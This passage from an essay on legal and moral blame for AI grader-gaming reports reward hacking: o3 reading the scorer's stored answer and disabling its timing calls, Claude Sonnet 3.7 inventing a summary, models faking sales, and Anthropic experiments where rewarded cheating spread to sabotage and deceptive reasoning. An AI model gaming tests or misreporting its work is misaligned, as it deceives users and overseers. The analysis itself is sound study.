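Companies can also benefit from a model's peculiar status when a legal claim depends on what the wrongdoer intended. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator, the company might say that the chatbot knew nothing and that no employee had seen the statement.

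In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue for closing this loophole. They say the law makes some claims depend on a person's state of mind mainly to protect human liberty, because people who fear liability for an honest mistake may stop speaking. A program has no such liberty to protect. They would therefore judge AI by objective standards, which depend on what a reasonable person would have done rather than what the defendant was thinking, and require the people and companies behind the AI to meet them. A company should not owe less care because it gave a job to an AI agent instead of an employee.

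Under the proposal's first method, courts presume that an AI intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its acts. If the coding agent told the customer that the fault was gone, a court could treat the statement as a deliberate lie and hold the firm responsible, much as employers answer for their staff. Under the second method, the court asks whether the firm took reasonable care in designing and training the agent. A careful firm would win under the second method but might lose under the first. For defamation, Ayres and Balkin choose the second and compare the chatbot to a badly designed product. The second method also fits training failures better, because it directs the court to examine the grader.

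Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to treat an AI's conduct as intentional, though under either approach a person or a company pays. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should call such conduct intentional under a particular rule.

### Control and knowledge

A court can settle who pays without deciding whether the model deserves blame. Philosophers usually say that someone deserves blame for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict and a looser version of these conditions. The strict version requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts. Under the looser version, which resembles negligence,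 a party is responsible if it caused the damage and should have foreseen and avoided it. A company can meet the looser version even if nobody in it wanted any harm. People who say that a model knowingly cheated are claiming that it meets the strict version.

Control is hard to judge in a model. Nobody forced the coding agent to fake its patch, and it sometimes attempted honest repairs, but training had changed how likely it was to do each. In an influential account, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that someone controls an act if they would behave differently when given a good enough reason. An investigator can test a model for something similar by adding a reason to the prompt and counting how often its behavior changes.

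METR did this with OpenAI's o3 model, on a task in which o3 had often planned to exploit the scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes adding four different instructions to the prompt and running each version 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that studies dangers from advanced AI, reprints the results:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to reward-hack |
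|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| To stick to approaches the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Not to cheat | 80% |
| Not to reward-hack | 70% |
| To take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers would use the result | 70% |

A difference of ten percentage points is only two runs, so none of these requests clearly helped. On this task, o3 hardly responded to reasons that would have stopped most people. METR also paid human testers according to their scores and knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

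A model's control over its cheating, in the limited sense of whether it stops when told to, seems to vary from task to task. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings that offered a way to cheat. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. Telling the models not to use that specific trick almost eliminated the cheating, but the same kind of instruction worked much less well on programming problems with a faulty test. The sales result also matters for the deployer's share of the blame, since a deployer that knows about a trick and could stop it with one sentence has little excuse for leaving the sentence out. But as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note, deployers seldom know every trick in advance.

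### The responsibility gap

If the model lacks the control or knowledge that blame requires, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued this in 2004. People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns from experience can acquire behaviour that neither of them chose or could have predicted. Matthias concluded that blaming them for that behaviour would be unjust, and that the machine could not be held responsible either. He called the result a *responsibility gap*.

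Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replied that such a gap would come from human decisions rather than the machine's complexity. Engineers can refuse to release a system they do not understand, and a society can insist that someone answer for it. Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, objected that responsibility takes several forms. A developer who could not have foreseen an accident can still owe the victim an explanation, repairs and a promise to change the training, even if it would be unfair to blame the developer harshly.

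Matthias's argument is weakest where the grader rewarded the harmful act. The designer may not have predicted the test-only patch, but they chose the tests and could have read the highest-scoring attempts and changed the scoring. Misgeneralisation is a harder case for his critics, because the behaviour may first appear in conditions that nobody thought to test. Even then, the designer decided how varied the training should be and when the model was ready for use.

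After some accidents, everyone involved will still be able to show that they took proper care. It isn't obvious that philosophers have to find a culprit for these. When lightning burns down a house, the owner needs insurance more than someone to blame. When a machine is involved, people may look for someone to punish anyway and settle on the nearest human, as Elish warned.

### When someone else installed the values

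A defender of the model might argue that it would not be at fault even if it acted knowingly and with full control, because people gave it the values it acted on. Philosophers have debated this issue for decades using thought experiments about humans.

In the best-known version, by Derk Pereboom, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Pereboom tells the story four times. In the first case, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to weigh reasons in a way that often favours himself. In the third, his family and community rigorously trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. In every case he acts on his own desires, approves of them and could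 respond to some reasons for acting differently. Pereboom expects readers to agree that the first Plum is not responsible. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make Plum responsible, so the ordinary Plum does not deserve blame either.

Critics reply to the argument in two ways. Michael McKenna starts from the ordinary Plum, whom most people would blame, and argues that if the cases really don't differ in any important way, a manipulated Plum who meets all the usual conditions may be responsible too. Harry Frankfurt had already taken the similar position that a desire's origin does not matter if the person wholeheartedly endorses it. Others, such as Fischer and Ravizza, say that history matters. They hold that a responsible agent must have taken ownership of how it makes decisions, which includes coming to see itself as a fair target of praise and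 blame. Someone whose values were implanted overnight in a laboratory has not done this.

A trained model is closest to Pereboom's second and third cases, since training shaped it before it met any customer. The comparison is imperfect because Plum had a normal human mind before anyone interfered, or would have had one without the interference, whereas a model has no earlier character for training to override. This helps the case for blaming the model, because nobody replaced its real values with false ones. But it also means that the model had no independent basis for resisting, and the developer supplied everything it could have used to judge its own habits.

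The neuroscientists also wanted Plum to kill, while most grader designers do not want the faulty behaviour their graders reward. Those designers are guilty of carelessness at most, unless they saw the behaviour and kept rewarding it.

Both camps can accept that the neuroscientists are responsible for White's death whether or not Plum is. Moral blame is not a fixed quantity, so finding that Plum deserves some would not reduce theirs. Likewise, nothing in the philosophical debate supports blaming a trainer less because the model is also to blame, though a jury's percentages can give that impression because they have to add up to 100. Even Pereboom, who thinks nobody deserves blame in the ordinary sense, accepts measures that protect people and reform offenders, so his view would easily justify withdrawing or retraining a dangerous model.

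### Models that can describe their own cheating

Those who think a trained agent can be responsible still require it to understand what it is doing. The boat-racing agent described earlier clearly did not, because it had no concept of a race. Such understanding is harder to rule out in current language models.

In one of METR's tasks, o3 had to write a fast version of a calculation for a graphics chip. METR's scoring program had already worked out the correct answer to check the result. o3's code searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the true running time, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

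o3 cheated in this way in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the second set because it could see the whole scoring function. METR also points out that its tests give a model no reward. If o3 learned to cheat in training, it must have learned on earlier tasks that METR could not inspect.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have since found the same kind of behaviour in every leading model they tested, all from 2025. Each model exploited its instructions some of the time in most of their eight settings. Grok 4 did so most and the Claude models least. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the scoring file, which checked only the format of the answers, and then invented a summary.

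The researchers also compared four pairs of open models, each before and after reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason. In every pair, the model cheated more often after this training, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Many of the training tasks involved code, so this pattern suggests that the training contributed to the cheating. The researchers could not tell whether the training had rewarded cheating itself or had encouraged a style of reasoning that leads to it. Rewarding cheating would count more heavily against the grader's designer.

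### Why a confession is weak evidence

o3's ten answers are better evidence of what it could recognise afterwards than of what it understood when it acted. METR asked the question after o3 had written the plan, so o3 only had to read a description of the trick and classify it. A model that had never attempted the task could probably have given the same answer. An investigator could check this by showing the plan to such a model and asking it the same question. If that model also answers "no" every time, o3's answers are not evidence of anything specific to o3.

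The question may also have led the model to answer "no". People rarely ask whether a plan fits someone's intentions unless they doubt it, and a model trained on human writing could pick up that hint. An investigator should ask the same question about honest solutions and see how often the model says "no". On some tasks o3 defended its exploits, so it did not automatically condemn everything.

Developers also train models to talk about honesty in conversation, often separately from the training that rewards them for completing tasks. A model can learn to condemn cheating in conversation and to cheat on tasks without connecting the two. The research on models' explanations described earlier also found that models' reports of their reasons are often wrong.

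Records made during the act are more convincing. In a comment in its own code, o3 called the stolen answer a "shortcut path" and noted that the code would skip the grader's timing calls. This shows that information about the scorer shaped the program while o3 was writing it. Such records still have limits. Models trained to reason refer more often to features of a task that make cheating possible, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether those models also notice the features more often. Agents that voice doubts and carry on regardless, as some of OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face break-in, raise the same difficulty.

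Even a model that knew its user would object might not understand why the objection matters. Similarly, some psychopaths can accurately say which acts are wrong but seem not to grasp why anyone should care, and philosophers disagree about whether that excuses them. So the evidence is enough to reject the claim that a leading model "couldn't have known" it was cheating, but it falls well short of showing the understanding that most accounts of blame require.

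If a model can reliably recognise its own exploits when asked, that bears more on the developer's blame than on the model's. During training, the developer can ask the model, or a copy of it, whether it exploited the grader, and use the answers to find the grader's faults. The developer can hardly call an exploit undiscoverable if it could have found it this way. METR prefers fixing the scoring to punishing the model, because the model might only learn to hide its cheating.

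### How a permitted cheat teaches a different lesson

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported experiments on what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. They continued training a pretrained model on text that was 99% ordinary and 1% invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. One trick was to end a test program early with a code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating, and it learned to cheat.

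Around the time it learned this, the model also began to misbehave in ways the grader had never rewarded. When the researchers had it work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When it was simply asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about deceiving its developers. The invented documents did not cause this by themselves, because the model did not misbehave more until the reinforcement learning. The misbehavior also appeared when the researchers described the tricks in a prompt instead of in documents.

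After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Adding a line to the training instructions that said cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The likely explanation is that rewarding a model for something it classes as forbidden also makes it more inclined to do other forbidden things, and that permitting the cheating weakens this effect.

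Both versions of the model earned the same rewards for the same cheating, but the trainer had described the cheating to them differently. This matters for the trainer's share of the blame because the trainer influences what a model learns from a flawed grader as well as which acts the grader rewards. If a rewarded coding trick leads to sabotage elsewhere, the model's developer can't escape blame simply by showing that no grader ever rewarded sabotage. Adding a sentence is also a precaution with a burden close to zero under the Hand formula, although a careful firm would still need to test whether the permission made its model cheat more in ordinary use.

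The remedy would not have helped the customer with the faulty payment system, because the model kept faking repairs. Only a better grader would have helped that customer.

The experiments also bear on how far a court should blame developers for wider misbehaviour. The researchers deliberately taught the model the tricks and chose tasks on which the tricks would work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released to the public, showed no misalignment on the same tests. Yet Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic had linked Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code for particular tests partly to rewards for doing so in training. Rewarded cheating therefore does not always lead to wider misbehaviour. A developer could reasonably say it had not expected cheating to spread in this way if it trained a model in 2024, but not if it found widespread cheating in its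 training logs in 2026.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Companies have often rewarded people for results that were easier to fake than to achieve. Wells Fargo, an American bank, set its branch staff demanding sales targets for accounts and other products. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion in a settlement with US authorities. As part of the settlement, it admitted that between 2002 and 2016 unrealistic goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without customers' consent.

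Both the staff who opened fake accounts and the executives who set the targets faced sanctions, so blaming one group did not rule out blaming the other. By September 2016, the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over the practices. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, later accepted a $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation. The board also took back tens of millions of dollars in pay from each of them.

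Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' sales test puts a model in much the same position. On the last day of the quarter, genuine sales fall short of the quota, and the model's emails give it chances to record a colleague's sale as its own or approve an excessive discount. This was among the settings where models cheated most. When the researchers let models reason for longer, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more and the Claude models cheated less, so a model's behavior depended on its developer's training as well as on the quota.

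The comparison supports assigning the model a smaller share of the blame than the bank employee. The bank did not create its employees' consciences, and they could refuse or resign, though some would have suffered badly for it. Many of their colleagues did refuse. In training, by contrast, if honest attempts score badly, each round makes them rarer. Dismissal also deprives an employee of income and warns others, whereas a model loses no wages when a developer withdraws it, and nobody knows whether the threat of withdrawal would similarly deter the next model.

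Wells Fargo dismissed people, but it also dropped its product sales goals. If it had kept the goals, the replacements would have faced the same pressure. A developer that withdraws a cheating model and trains another against the same grader makes the mistake of leaving that pressure in place. It should bear a larger share of the blame for the next failure because it has had a warning.

### Whom ordinary people blame

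Jurors will bring their own intuitions to these questions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested such intuitions in five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a user and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the loss, was to blame for it and could have foreseen it. The two ratings did not have to add up to 100.

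In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money and an AI that chose to do it by hacking. They gave the AI an average of 78.4 for blame and the user 45. The second experiment, with 159 recruits, varied how much the AI had decided for itself:

| Who decided what | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Effect size for blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
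| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 | 0.96 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 0.48 |
| AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 | 0.44 |

The effect size is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied from person to person. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. People blamed the AI more than the user once the AI chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

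The third experiment, with 160 recruits, swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack. The human's blame rose to about 94, about 20 points more than the AI had received for the same decision. Participants seem to blame an AI readily but hold a person to a higher standard.

In the fourth experiment, the most relevant to developers, another 160 recruits read versions that included the company that had built the AI. In one, the company released the AI even though its security tests had shown that it could attack banks; in the other, it never ran the tests. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause in both versions, and their judgements differed little between the two. Negligence law usually treats these cases differently, because actually knowing about a danger makes the carelessness worse. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the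 user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed those of the AI.

The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this split lowered the user's blame from 49.7 to 28.2, even though the theft was the same. A lawyer could therefore shift blame away from a client by describing each part of a system separately, without adding any facts about what the client did.

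The participants rated short stories with undisputed facts, and they had no judge to instruct them and no award to divide. Their ratings still suggest that jurors might assign a model a large share of the blame if a court allowed it. The AI's share would be about 60% if the ratings in the middle row of the table were converted to percentages of the total blame. Where each party pays only its own share, the victim could lose that part of the award. AB 316 is useful for this reason, even though no defendant is known to have won with the defence it bars. A judge elsewhere could get a similar result by leaving the model off the form on which jurors assign percentages.

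### Making the model a legal person

Some scholars would let people sue the AI itself when there is no one else to sue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI could have a duty to pay for harm without a right to vote, and nobody would first have to decide whether it was conscious. They compare this to maritime law, in which a claimant can sue a ship itself. If the owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the judgment.

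Their strongest example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps operating after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person left to sue. A court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software, which would help the victim. But in most failures that begin with a grader, a company trained the model, sells access to it and has money of its own.

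Shruti Rajagopalan, in an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers can all be legal persons, but each has always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any such human. Giving the agent a legal name would not supply a responsible human, and requiring one would be useful even if the agent remained property. Gervais and Nay similarly hold that attributing an AI's conduct to people and companies achieves what personhood proposals are meant to achieve.

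The more practical difficulty is that an agent may not have enough money to compensate the people it harms. An agent with $40,000 can't pay for a $2 million injury, and its software may be worth little to a buyer if copies are running elsewhere. Lawmakers could require each agent to carry insurance, but its developer or deployer would pay the premium, so this would amount to compulsory insurance for companies. That might still be worthwhile, because insurers could charge more for models whose developers never check their graders, which would give developers a reason to check them.

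Much depends on whether the agent's liability would add to the company's or replace it. Maritime law offers a model for agent liability, but it also shows the risk of letting that liability replace the owner's. American law has long let shipowners limit what they pay for some accidents to the value of the ship after the voyage, which is almost nothing if the ship sank. If a developer could limit its liability to its agent's assets, it would have a strong incentive to keep those assets small.

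## Turning the findings into percentages

Once jurors know what the grader rewarded, what each party did and what each could have foreseen, they have to assign percentages of blame that add up to 100, with very little guidance on how to do it.

### What a jury weighs

The American Law Institute produced the volume on dividing liability in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* because nearly every state had adopted some form of comparative fault. Guttel and Leshem (2014) quote the volume's two main factors for dividing liability in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*. The first is "the nature of the person's risk creating conduct", which covers how dangerous the conduct was and whether the party knew or cared about the danger. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

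A grader designer who saw faked repairs in the training logs and kept the scoring unchanged deserves more blame under the conduct factor. The same designer deserves less under the causal factor if a deployer then retrained the model so heavily that the original habit barely mattered. The Restatement has no rule for combining the two factors, and no evidence could show which method is right. Suppose jurors score a developer 6 out of 10 for carelessness and a deployer 3, and score both 5 for causal connection. If the jurors add the scores, the developer has 11 of the 19 points, or 58% of the blame. If they multiply them, it has 30 of 45, or 67%. On a $10 million award, the difference is about $880,000.

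In practice jurors seldom use arithmetic. A California instruction that the defendants proposed in *Hedding Kelton v. Madrigal* (2023) gives them little guidance. If more than one person's fault was a substantial factor in the harm, jurors assign each person a percentage on the verdict form, totaling 100. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3933. Damages From Multiple Defendants* (2025), one of the state's standard jury instructions, jurors also decide the total damages but do not divide the money themselves.

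The comparison is even stranger when one party was careless and another is strictly liable for a defective product. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the Supreme Court of California let juries compare the two despite the objection that nobody can. The court thought a rough division was fairer than making one side bear the whole loss.

A percentage is therefore a judgement about how much each party ought to bear. The Miami jury in *Benavides* put 67% on the driver, and no measurement could have shown that the correct figure was 64%. Evidence can show that a division is unreasonable, but it can't establish a single correct one.

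### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury divided responsibility between two companies whose products were allegedly designed to hold children's attention. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram a few years later. She said they had addicted her and worsened her depression and anxiety.

K.G.M.'s lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, videos that start automatically and frequent notifications. They avoided blaming the posts because of Section 230, the federal law at issue in *Lemmon*. *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that jurors were told to ignore the content she saw. She did not have to prove that social media was the only cause of her illness, only that each company's negligence was a substantial factor.

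The jury answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). It found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram. It also found that Meta knew or should have known of a danger to minors that users would not recognise, and failed to warn of it as a reasonable company would have. The jury found that both failures were substantial factors in K.G.M.'s harm. It found YouTube negligent too, and Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury faulted both platforms over warnings.

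In the social media harms trial of Meta and Google, the questions on Meta's verdict form concerned negligence and warnings, not strict liability for a defect. The verdict therefore helps a plaintiff who argues that a company carelessly chose a harmful design. It does little to settle whether software is a product, although *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, describes it as treating social media apps as defective products.

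The jury put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages, which it divided in the same proportions.

| | Share | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 70% | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
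| YouTube | 30% | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |

Jurors voted 10–2 on negligence but only 9–3 on damages and the division of fault, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). California requires nine votes out of twelve, so the percentages passed with the minimum.

The form for the percentages had a blank for each company and no space for reasons. YouTube had argued that K.G.M. watched its short videos for only about a minute a day on average, and that her use of the site declined as she got older. Jurors who believed this may have thought YouTube's causal connection was weaker. The jurors had also seen internal Meta documents about attracting children, so they may have thought Meta's conduct was worse. Either view, or a compromise between jurors who held different views, could explain the 40-point gap.

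Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding that, in YouTube's case, K.G.M.'s harms "flowed directly from that design architecture" and not from content. She also rejected the companies' arguments under Section 230 and the First Amendment. On punitive damages, she found substantial evidence that Meta showed a "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors, according to a press release from the plaintiff's side, the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026).

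Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeals appeared to still be pending in early December 2026.

*K.G.M.* shows that jurors will blame a company for what it designed a product to achieve, which is encouraging for plaintiffs who want to blame a grader. It is a less helpful model for dividing that blame. Meta and YouTube made separate products that reached the same person, and either could have caused some harm without the other. By contrast, a developer, its data supplier and a deployer all contribute to one model, and one party's mistake may do no harm unless another party also makes one.

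### Who pays on a $10 million award

Suppose a developer buys tests from a data supplier and trains a coding agent on them. The tests accept stored answers, and the developer ignores signs in its logs that the agent is exploiting this. A maintenance firm deploys the agent to repair a hospital's infusion pumps and leaves its own monitor switched off. The agent fakes a repair. The hospital, the user in this case, has turned off its alarm, and a patient receives the wrong dose. A jury sets the damages at $10 million and assigns 55% of the responsibility to the developer, 10% to the supplier, 25% to the maintenance firm and 10% to the hospital.

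Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share. The patient collects $5.5 million from the developer, $1 million from the supplier, $2.5 million from the deployer and $1 million from the hospital.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the whole $10 million from the developer, or even from the hospital. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes this option in Pennsylvania law, where a plaintiff who had collected the full judgment from one party could not pursue the others for more. If the developer pays the full amount, it can recover $4.5 million from the other three. Guttel and Leshem point out that after these contribution claims, each party pays the same as under several liability.

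That is true only while everyone can pay. If the supplier is insolvent, the patient loses the supplier's $1 million under several liability. Under joint and several liability, a developer that paid the full award has to cover the supplier's share as well as its own, unless the state divides the supplier's share among the remaining parties. Some states do this in proportion to fault. The remaining shares add up to 90%, so the developer then pays 55/90 of the award, the deployer 25/90 and the hospital 10/90.

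| Who ends up paying (in $ millions) | Everyone solvent | Supplier insolvent, several liability | Supplier insolvent, developer absorbs the loss | Supplier insolvent, loss spread among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5.50 | 5.50 | 6.50 | 6.11 |
| Supplier | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| Hospital | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| **Patient receives** | **10.00** | **9.00** | **10.00** | **10.00** |

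Joint and several liability is harshest on a defendant with a small share of the blame and plenty of money. If the hospital were the only solvent defendant, it could owe the full $10 million despite having only 10% of the blame. Under several liability, it would owe $1 million, and the patient, who did nothing wrong, would bear the other $9 million of the loss.

Many states use a mixture. In Texas, a defendant generally becomes liable for the whole award only when its share exceeds 50%. The jury's 55% would therefore make the developer liable for all $10 million, while a finding of 50% would have limited it to $5 million. California makes defendants in ordinary negligence cases jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $4 million of the patient's award were for economic losses and $6 million for pain and suffering, the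 supplier's insolvency would cost the patient 10% of the $6 million, or $600,000.

The calculation changes if the user is also the injured person. Suppose a patient who runs the agent on a pump at home is 10% responsible for their own injury. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the judge reduces a $10 million award by that percentage, to $9 million. Some states bar recovery altogether when the plaintiff's share reaches 50%. In those states, a plaintiff found 49% responsible could recover $5.1 million and one found 50% responsible would get nothing, even though no jury can judge blame precisely enough to justify that difference.

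### Dividing the harm by formula

Since juries divide blame by judgement, a formula may seem attractive. Two well-known ones give very different answers for the hospital accident.

Suppose the pump shuts down automatically only if the deployer's monitor and the hospital's alarm both report a fault, so that a single false alarm cannot interrupt treatment. The patient is therefore harmed if the grader is flawed (G) and either the monitor is off (M) or the alarm is off (A). In this case all three failures occurred. For now, G includes the supplier's tests and the developer's decision to rely on them.

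The but-for test works badly here. Without the flawed grader there would have been no injury, so G meets the test. But if the deployer had switched on its monitor, the hospital's alarm would still have been off and the pump would have kept running. The hospital can make the same argument about the deployer's monitor. Taken literally, the test excuses each of them because the other was also careless. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) rules out this excuse, because a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor remains responsible even if someone else's conduct was too.

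#### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing a group's gains among its members, and it can also divide a loss. The failures are treated as occurring one at a time, and the harm is assigned to whichever failure completes the conditions for it. Each failure's share is the average of what it is assigned across every possible order.

| Order of failures | Failure that completes the conditions |
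|---|---|
| G, M, A | M |
| G, A, M | A |
| M, G, A | G |
| A, G, M | G |
| M, A, G | G |
| A, M, G | G |

The grader completes the conditions in four of the six orders, and the monitor and the alarm in one each. The grader's share is therefore 2/3, and the monitor and the alarm have 1/6 each.

The general formula for party i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of parties, S runs over every group that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that group, and v is 1 if the group's failures are enough to cause the harm and 0 if they are not. For the monitor, the only group that counts is the grader alone, with a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6. For the grader, the monitor alone counts for 1/6, the alarm alone for 1/6 and the two together for 1/3, making 2/3.

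Under this method, the shares always add up to the whole harm, two parties whose failures are interchangeable get equal shares, and a party whose failure never makes a difference gets nothing.

#### The degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004. They ask how far the actual situation was from one in which a party's failure alone would have decided the outcome. If k is the smallest number of other facts that one would have to change to reach such a situation, while the harm still occurs, then

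degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1).

Repairing the flawed grader would have prevented the injury without any other change, so k is 0 and the grader's degree of responsibility is 1. Switching on the monitor would have saved the patient only if the alarm had also been on. That requires one other change, so k is 1 and the deployer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the hospital's is 1/2.

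These numbers add up to 2 because each measures one party's responsibility separately, not its share of a total. In Chockler and Halpern's example of an election that a candidate wins 11–0, each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five other votes would have to change before that voter's own vote could decide the result. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1.

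Nothing in Chockler and Halpern's definition justifies rescaling the hospital's numbers to add up to 1, but a court could do it by dividing each by 2. The grader would then get 50% and the other two failures 25% each. On a $10 million award, the grader's builders would owe $5 million, instead of the $6.67 million they would owe under the Shapley value.

#### What the formulas leave out

Both methods use only the causal structure of the accident. Suppose nobody could have discovered the grader's flaw, and the deployer had read a warning about faked repairs before turning off the monitor to save $400 a month. A jury would probably put most of the blame on the deployer, but the grader's share under the Shapley value would still be two-thirds, and the deployer's degree of responsibility would still be 1/2.

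Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure of *blame* that takes account of foresight. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the party thought possible, weighted by how likely each one was. Suppose the deployer thought there was a 20% chance that the repair was fake, and a 50% chance that the hospital's alarm was off. If the repair was fake and the alarm was on, the deployer's responsibility would be 1. If the alarm was off too, it would be 1/2. Its blame is

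0.20 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15.

The deployer's blame would be 0.45 if a warning had raised its estimate of the chance of a fake repair to 60%. This measure is closer to how a jury thinks, but if the court used actual beliefs, a deployer that never considered the danger would have no blame. The court would have to use what a careful deployer would have believed, which is most of what a negligence trial has to decide. The measure also omits the cost of keeping the monitor on, so it can't show whether the deployer behaved reasonably.

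*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) offers numerical measures of agency and intention for automated agents, partly to help decide who is responsible after an accident. These measures might help show whether the coding agent was aiming for a fake repair, but they would not show whether the people who trained it took enough care.

The Shapley value also depends on how finely someone divides the accident. If the grader's failure is split into the supplier's faulty tests (G1) and the developer's failure to check them (G2), and correcting either would have prevented the injury, the monitor and the alarm now each complete the conditions in only 2 of the 24 possible orders. The supplier and the developer each do so in 10.

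| Failure | Shapley value, grader as one failure | Shapley value, grader as two | Degree of responsibility, grader as two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's faulty tests | 66.7% in total | 41.7% | 1 |
| Developer's failure to check | (included above) | 41.7% | 1 |
| Deployer's monitor off | 16.7% | 8.3% | 1/2 |
| Hospital's alarm off | 16.7% | 8.3% | 1/2 |

The deployer's share has halved, even though nothing about the accident has changed. The supplier now bears as much as the developer, although the invented jury assigned 10% to the supplier and 55% to the developer after considering what each knew. The degrees of responsibility for the monitor and the alarm stay the same, which is an advantage of not requiring the numbers to add up to 100%.

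These methods are useful for checking an argument about causation. For example, they show that the deployer and the hospital can't both avoid responsibility by blaming each other. But a court that adopted either method's result as the final division of blame would ignore the conduct half of the Restatement's test.

### Making the cheapest preventer pay

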